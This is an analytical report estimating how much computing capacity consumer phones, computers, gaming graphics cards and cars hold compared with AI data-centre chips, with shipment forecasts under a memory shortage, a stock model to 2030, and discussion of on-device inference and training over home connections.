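Market researchers count "AI-capable" devices by their own definitions. Counterpoint Research's *GenAI Smartphone Share to Rise to 45% of Global Shipments in 2026* (2026) forecasts that phones able to run generative AI will make up 45% of shipments in 2026, up from 36% in 2025, and 52% in 2027. Total shipments are falling, so the number of these phones shipped grows much more slowly than their share, from about 450 million in 2025 to about 490 million in 2026 by Counterpoint's figures.

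Cumulative shipments of AI-capable phones passed 500 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to Counterpoint Research. Adding the phones sold since then brings the total to about 1.1 billion by the end of 2026, a little over a fifth of all phones in use. Few people seem to have bought them for the AI, which Counterpoint found "has yet to give consumers a compelling reason to upgrade".

Gartner (2024) defines an AI PC as one with a built-in NPU, so an 11-TOPS laptop and an 80-TOPS one count the same. Its forecasts have been too high. In September 2024 it expected 114 million AI PCs to ship in 2025. Gartner (2025) cut that to 77.8 million, or 31% of the market, and predicted 55% for 2026. Gartner (2026) then said AI PCs would not reach 50% until 2028 because memory had raised their prices. If the share in 2026 is about 40%, roughly 240 million AI PCs have shipped since 2023, which is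 about one in six of the computers in use.

### The memory shortage

Device sales have fallen sharply. Manufacturers shipped only 255.3 million phones in the third quarter of 2026, according to the market research firm IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026) gives IDC's December forecast.

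| Shipments (millions) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones | 1,267 | 1,090 | 953 | 983 |
| Personal computers | 296 | 255 | 227 | 236 |

These forecasts have changed quickly. In December 2025, the pessimistic scenario in IDC's *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025) was a 5.2% fall in phone shipments in 2026, and the fall now looks like 14%. In May, IDC (2026) still expected a further decline of only 1.1% in 2027, but by December it expected 12.6%. Counterpoint forecasts that 81 phones will ship in 2027 for every 100 shipped in 2025, according to GeekRadar's *Why a 6% smartphone rebound would still leave shipments below 2025* (2026), while IDC's figures imply 75.

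Data centres and phones compete for memory because the three makers of high-bandwidth memory also make phone memory, on the same kind of silicon wafer. IDC calls this "a zero-sum game" because a wafer used for an Nvidia GPU's memory is not available for a phone's. AI customers have now secured about half of the world's memory production capacity, according to TechSpot. Memory costs rose nearly 300% in a year, according to *Global Smartphone Shipments Fall 6.7% in Q2 2026* (Popal, Kaur and colleagues, 2026).

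Micron has said that a gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory uses about three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. The 288 gigabytes in one GB300 therefore use about the same wafer area as 864 gigabytes of ordinary memory, enough for 108 phones with 8 gigabytes each. If those phones averaged 10 TOPS, they would total about 1,080 TOPS, compared with 5,000 for the GB300. Moving memory from phones to AI chips thus lowers the consumer share of computing capacity but raises the world total.

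Falling phone shipments reduce consumer capacity less than the shipment figures suggest, because most of the lost sales are of slow phones. IDC expects sales of phones under $200 to drop from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027 (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive*). If such phones average 2 TOPS, the drop would cut the capacity added each year by 0.7 × 10^21 operations per second, or 2% of the capacity of all phones in use. IDC expects iPhone shipments to fall only 2.8% in 2027.

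### A stock model to 2030

The stock at the end of each year is what survives from the year before plus that year's sales:

capacity this year = capacity last year − capacity of retired devices + (new shipments × average speed of a new device)

The model starts from the central 8-bit estimates for phones, ordinary computers and gaming graphics. Shipments follow IDC's forecasts until 2028 and then grow 3% a year. The model counts five-sixths of computers as ordinary. There is no comparable forecast for gaming graphics, so those figures are assumptions.

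| Input | Phones | Ordinary computers | Gaming graphics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipments, 2026 (millions) | 1,090 | 213 | 60 |
| Shipments, 2030 (millions) | 1,042 | 209 | 50 |
| Years in use, 2026 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Years in use, 2030 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Average new device, 2026 (TOPS) | 10 | 13 | 89 |
| Yearly growth in that speed | 25% | 25% | 15% |

The model has to lengthen phone lifetimes when sales fall, because people who put off buying a new phone usually keep using the old one. With sales this low and a fixed four-year life, the number of phones in use would drop from 4.8 billion to 4.0 billion. A five-year life keeps the number near 5 billion. Gartner expects computer lifetimes to rise too, by 15% for businesses and 20% for consumers by the end of 2026.

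The stock of phones at the end of 2026 has a capacity of 35 × 10^21 operations per second. In 2027, retiring three-quarters of the phones sold in 2023 removes 4.5 × 10^21, and new sales add 953 million × 12.5 TOPS, or 11.9 × 10^21, which brings the total to 42.4 × 10^21. The table continues this calculation to 2030.

| End of year | Phones (10^21) | Ordinary computers (10^21) | Gaming graphics (10^21) | Total (10^21) |
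|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 35 | 10 | 18 | 62 |
| 2027 | 42 | 12 | 20 | 74 |
| 2028 | 52 | 15 | 23 | 90 |
| 2029 | 66 | 19 | 27 | 111 |
| 2030 | 83 | 24 | 31 | 138 |

The total grows 2.2-fold, or 22% a year. The starting level for phones, an average of 10 TOPS per new phone, may be too low. IDC's figures imply about 254 million iPhones in 2026. At 35 TOPS each, these alone would contribute 8 TOPS to the average, so all Android phones together would contribute only 2. Starting from 15 TOPS and raising the older phones in proportion would increase every phone figure by half but leave the phones' growth rate unchanged.

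Changing one input at a time shows how much each matters for the 2030 phone total of 83 × 10^21.

| Input | Low case | High case | Phone total, 2030 (10^21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed growth of new phones | 10% a year | 40% a year | 62 to 111 |
| Shipments from 2027 | 850 million a year | Back to 1,250 million by 2029 | 72 to 95 |
| Lifetime in 2030 | 4 years | 6 years | 72 to 94 |

Growth in accelerator speed affects the projection most and is the hardest input to forecast, because NPU ratings have tended to jump and then stay flat for years. Assuming that phones stay in use a year longer adds little capacity, because the extra phones counted are the slowest ones.

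### When the consumer share would rise

The projected AI total of 50 million H100e at the end of 2026 equals 99 × 10^21 operations per second, so phones and computers would have 39% of the combined AI and consumer total. By the end of 2030, the central projection for AI chips is 1 billion H100e, which would cut the consumer share to 7%. Under the slower and faster AI projections, the share would be 9% and 4%, respectively. If new phones and computers improved 40% a year and gaming cards 30%, the consumer share under the central projection would rise only to 9%.

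To keep the share at 39%, new phones would have to become about 2.6 times as fast every year. The average phone sold in 2030 would then have over 400 TOPS, half the speed of an RTX 5090. That GPU draws 575 watts, while a phone can get rid of about 5 watts of heat.

The consumer share would also rise if AI capacity grew more slowly than 22% a year. If companies stopped buying AI chips at the end of 2026 and every existing one kept working, phones and computers would have a 58% share by 2030. A collapse in AI spending would also leave more memory chips for phones, which would raise the consumer share further.

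Cars are the class most likely to outgrow these projections. Sixty million new cars with 400 dense TOPS each would add 24 × 10^21 operations per second by 2030, as much as all ordinary computers, but this would raise the consumer share by only about one percentage point.

Consumer hardware should keep its lead longer in FP32. If AI chips kept the GB200's ratio of FP32 to 8-bit speed, 1 billion H100e would have 3.2 × 10^22 FP32 FLOP/s, about twice what consumer hardware would reach at 15% growth a year. But chipmakers have been giving FP32 a shrinking share of each chip, so AI chips may still be behind consumer hardware in 2030.

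### Running AI on a phone

A phone can use very little of its rated speed to generate text. *EnerInfer*, a 2026 study of energy use, ran a small model with 1.5 billion weights and got 690 tokens in 40 seconds at the default settings. At two operations per weight for each token, that is about 0.05 TOPS, or 0.15% of the peak speed of an NPU rated at 35 TOPS.

Memory bandwidth explains most of this, as it does for a data-centre chip serving only one user. The hardware is better suited to reading prompts. *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* (2026) found that phone NPUs often processed more than 1,000 prompt tokens per second. When generating text, they were frequently slower than the phone's CPU and GPU, which often produced 20 to 70 tokens per second.

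Heat is the next limit. In the *EnerInfer* (2026) test, the phone reached its temperature limit after those 40 seconds. A slower, energy-saving setting lasted 165 seconds and produced 1,784 tokens. *LLM Inference at the Edge* (2026) ran models repeatedly on two phones. An iPhone 16 Pro lost 41.5% of its speed, starting at 40 tokens per second and settling at 24, while a Galaxy S24 Ultra lost 15%. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) treats heat as a hardware constraint because phones have no fan and cool only through their glass and metal cases. It suggests switching to a smaller model when the phone gets hot.

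A phone drawing 5 watts would also empty a typical 19-watt-hour battery in under four hours, so sustained work has to wait until the phone is charging. If 0.1% of owners took part, as with Folding@home, and offered their phones for eight hours a night, and heat slowed every phone as much as it slowed the iPhone, the world's 5 billion phones would supply an average of 7 × 10^18 operations per second at peak speed. That equals about 3,400 H100s. Even if one owner in ten took part, the total would be under 1% of the capacity of today's AI chips.

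### Models that fit on a gaming card

Gaming cards are much more useful for AI. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models that fit on a single card matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The lag was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a little over 7 on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 on a ranking by human preference.

Which models fit depends on memory:

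memory needed = weights + stored context + about 2 gibibytes for the software

Epoch assumed that each 4-bit weight takes about 0.54 bytes with overhead and that a context of 8,000 tokens takes 6.6 gibibytes. An RTX 5090 has 29.8 gibibytes (32 gigabytes) of memory, which leaves room for about 40 billion weights. An RTX 4090 has room for 27 billion. Reasoning models can write 20,000 tokens for one answer, which increases the stored context to about 15 gibibytes. By the same formula, the 5090 could then hold only about 25 billion weights and the 4090 about 11 billion.

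The real lag may be longer than the benchmarks suggest, since developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests. Repeating the estimate with 2026 models would be the best way to check, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists no newer estimate for gaming cards. For open models of any size, it lists an average lag of four months, estimated in May 2026, and a lag of 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity, estimated that October. A model that fits on one card can at most equal the best open model, so its lag must be at least as long.

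*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best open model that could run on a laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory. The top score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 10 to 47 between May 2024 and May 2026, although the laptop's memory stayed the same. The article describes this as intelligence doubling every 10.7 months, but twice the score doesn't mean twice the intelligence. The rise is still good evidence that better models can make old hardware more useful without adding any FLOP/s. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) reports that accuracy per watt on local hardware improved 5.3-fold from 2023 to 2025, through both better models and better chips.

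The models in this comparison are within reach of fewer people than Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) suggests. It concludes that billions of people have access to models that can run on a personal computer. Only a few per cent of the graphics cards in Steam's survey have 24 gigabytes of memory or more, and most ordinary computers have 8 or 16 gigabytes in total. The memory shortage also makes upgrading expensive.

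### Training over home internet connections

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, a method for training a model over slow connections. Each machine trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps before sending the others the changes to its weights. This cuts communication by a factor of several hundred compared with sharing results after every step.

The start-up Prime Intellect used a version of it in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, across three continents on 1 trillion tokens. In March 2026 the Templar project reported Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens by participants who could join over the internet without permission. The two runs took 6 × 10^22 and 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, so even the larger used about 1/2,000 of the computation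 estimated for GPT-6 Astra.

Both projects used data-centre GPUs in scattered places, which is very different from using home computers. Common training methods need around 16 bytes of memory per weight, or 160 gigabytes for a model the size of INTELLECT-1, so a 32-gigabyte gaming card could train only about 2 billion weights. A larger model can be split between homes, but the machines must then again exchange data at every step. Uploading weight changes is less of a problem. Sending 10 gigabytes at 20 megabits per second takes 67 minutes, which is acceptable if each machine trains alone for many hours, and newer methods compress the changes much further.

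Even if researchers solved all of these problems, a million RTX 5060s, at their halved speed for training and 40% utilisation, would need about a year to perform as many operations as GPT-6 Astra's training took. By comparison, Folding@home had 280,000 GPUs at its peak.

Reinforcement learning may suit home machines better, because much of the work is generating attempts at a task. A volunteer's computer can do that on its own and send back only text. Prime Intellect tried this in 2025 with INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights. But each machine has to download the updated model regularly, and downloading its 64 gigabytes takes 85 minutes at 100 megabits per second.

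### Parked cars and home machines as a fleet

In October 2025 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, suggested using parked Teslas to run AI models. He argued that 100 million cars, each with computing hardware that draws a kilowatt, would provide 100 gigawatts, and that the cars already have power and cooling. This is a serious advantage while data centres wait years for grid connections.

Tesla's fleet is about 9 million cars. The company sells fewer than 2 million a year, so at that rate the fleet would take more than 45 years to reach 100 million. If all 9 million cars had the 2019 computer, their combined peak would be 1.3 × 10^21 operations per second, or 650,000 H100e. That is more than SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025, and newer cars have faster computers. But the 2019 computer has only about 8 gigabytes of memory, so cars with it could run only small models, not anything close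 to the leading ones.

Owners would also want compensation, because drawing a kilowatt for eight hours every night uses about 2,900 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs about $500 at typical US household prices. An unplugged car would use around a tenth of its battery capacity each night. Companies may hesitate too, because anyone with physical access to a car might be able to extract the model's weights or other people's data.

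Similar objections apply to home computers, and engineers have tested some of the technical ones. The Petals project, begun in 2022, spread a model with 176 billion weights over volunteers' graphics cards, with a few layers on each. Every token had to pass through the whole chain of machines, and the system produced about one token per second. If each transfer takes 50 milliseconds, the transfers alone take a second per token in a chain of 20 machines, however fast the cards are.

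Home machines also use more electricity for the same work. An RTX 5090 performs about 1.5 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt, and a GB300 about 3.6 trillion. Cooling and other equipment in data centres narrow the gap, but households usually pay more for electricity. A shared fleet therefore makes most sense for small models and independent tasks that can wait, on hardware that people have already bought for something else.
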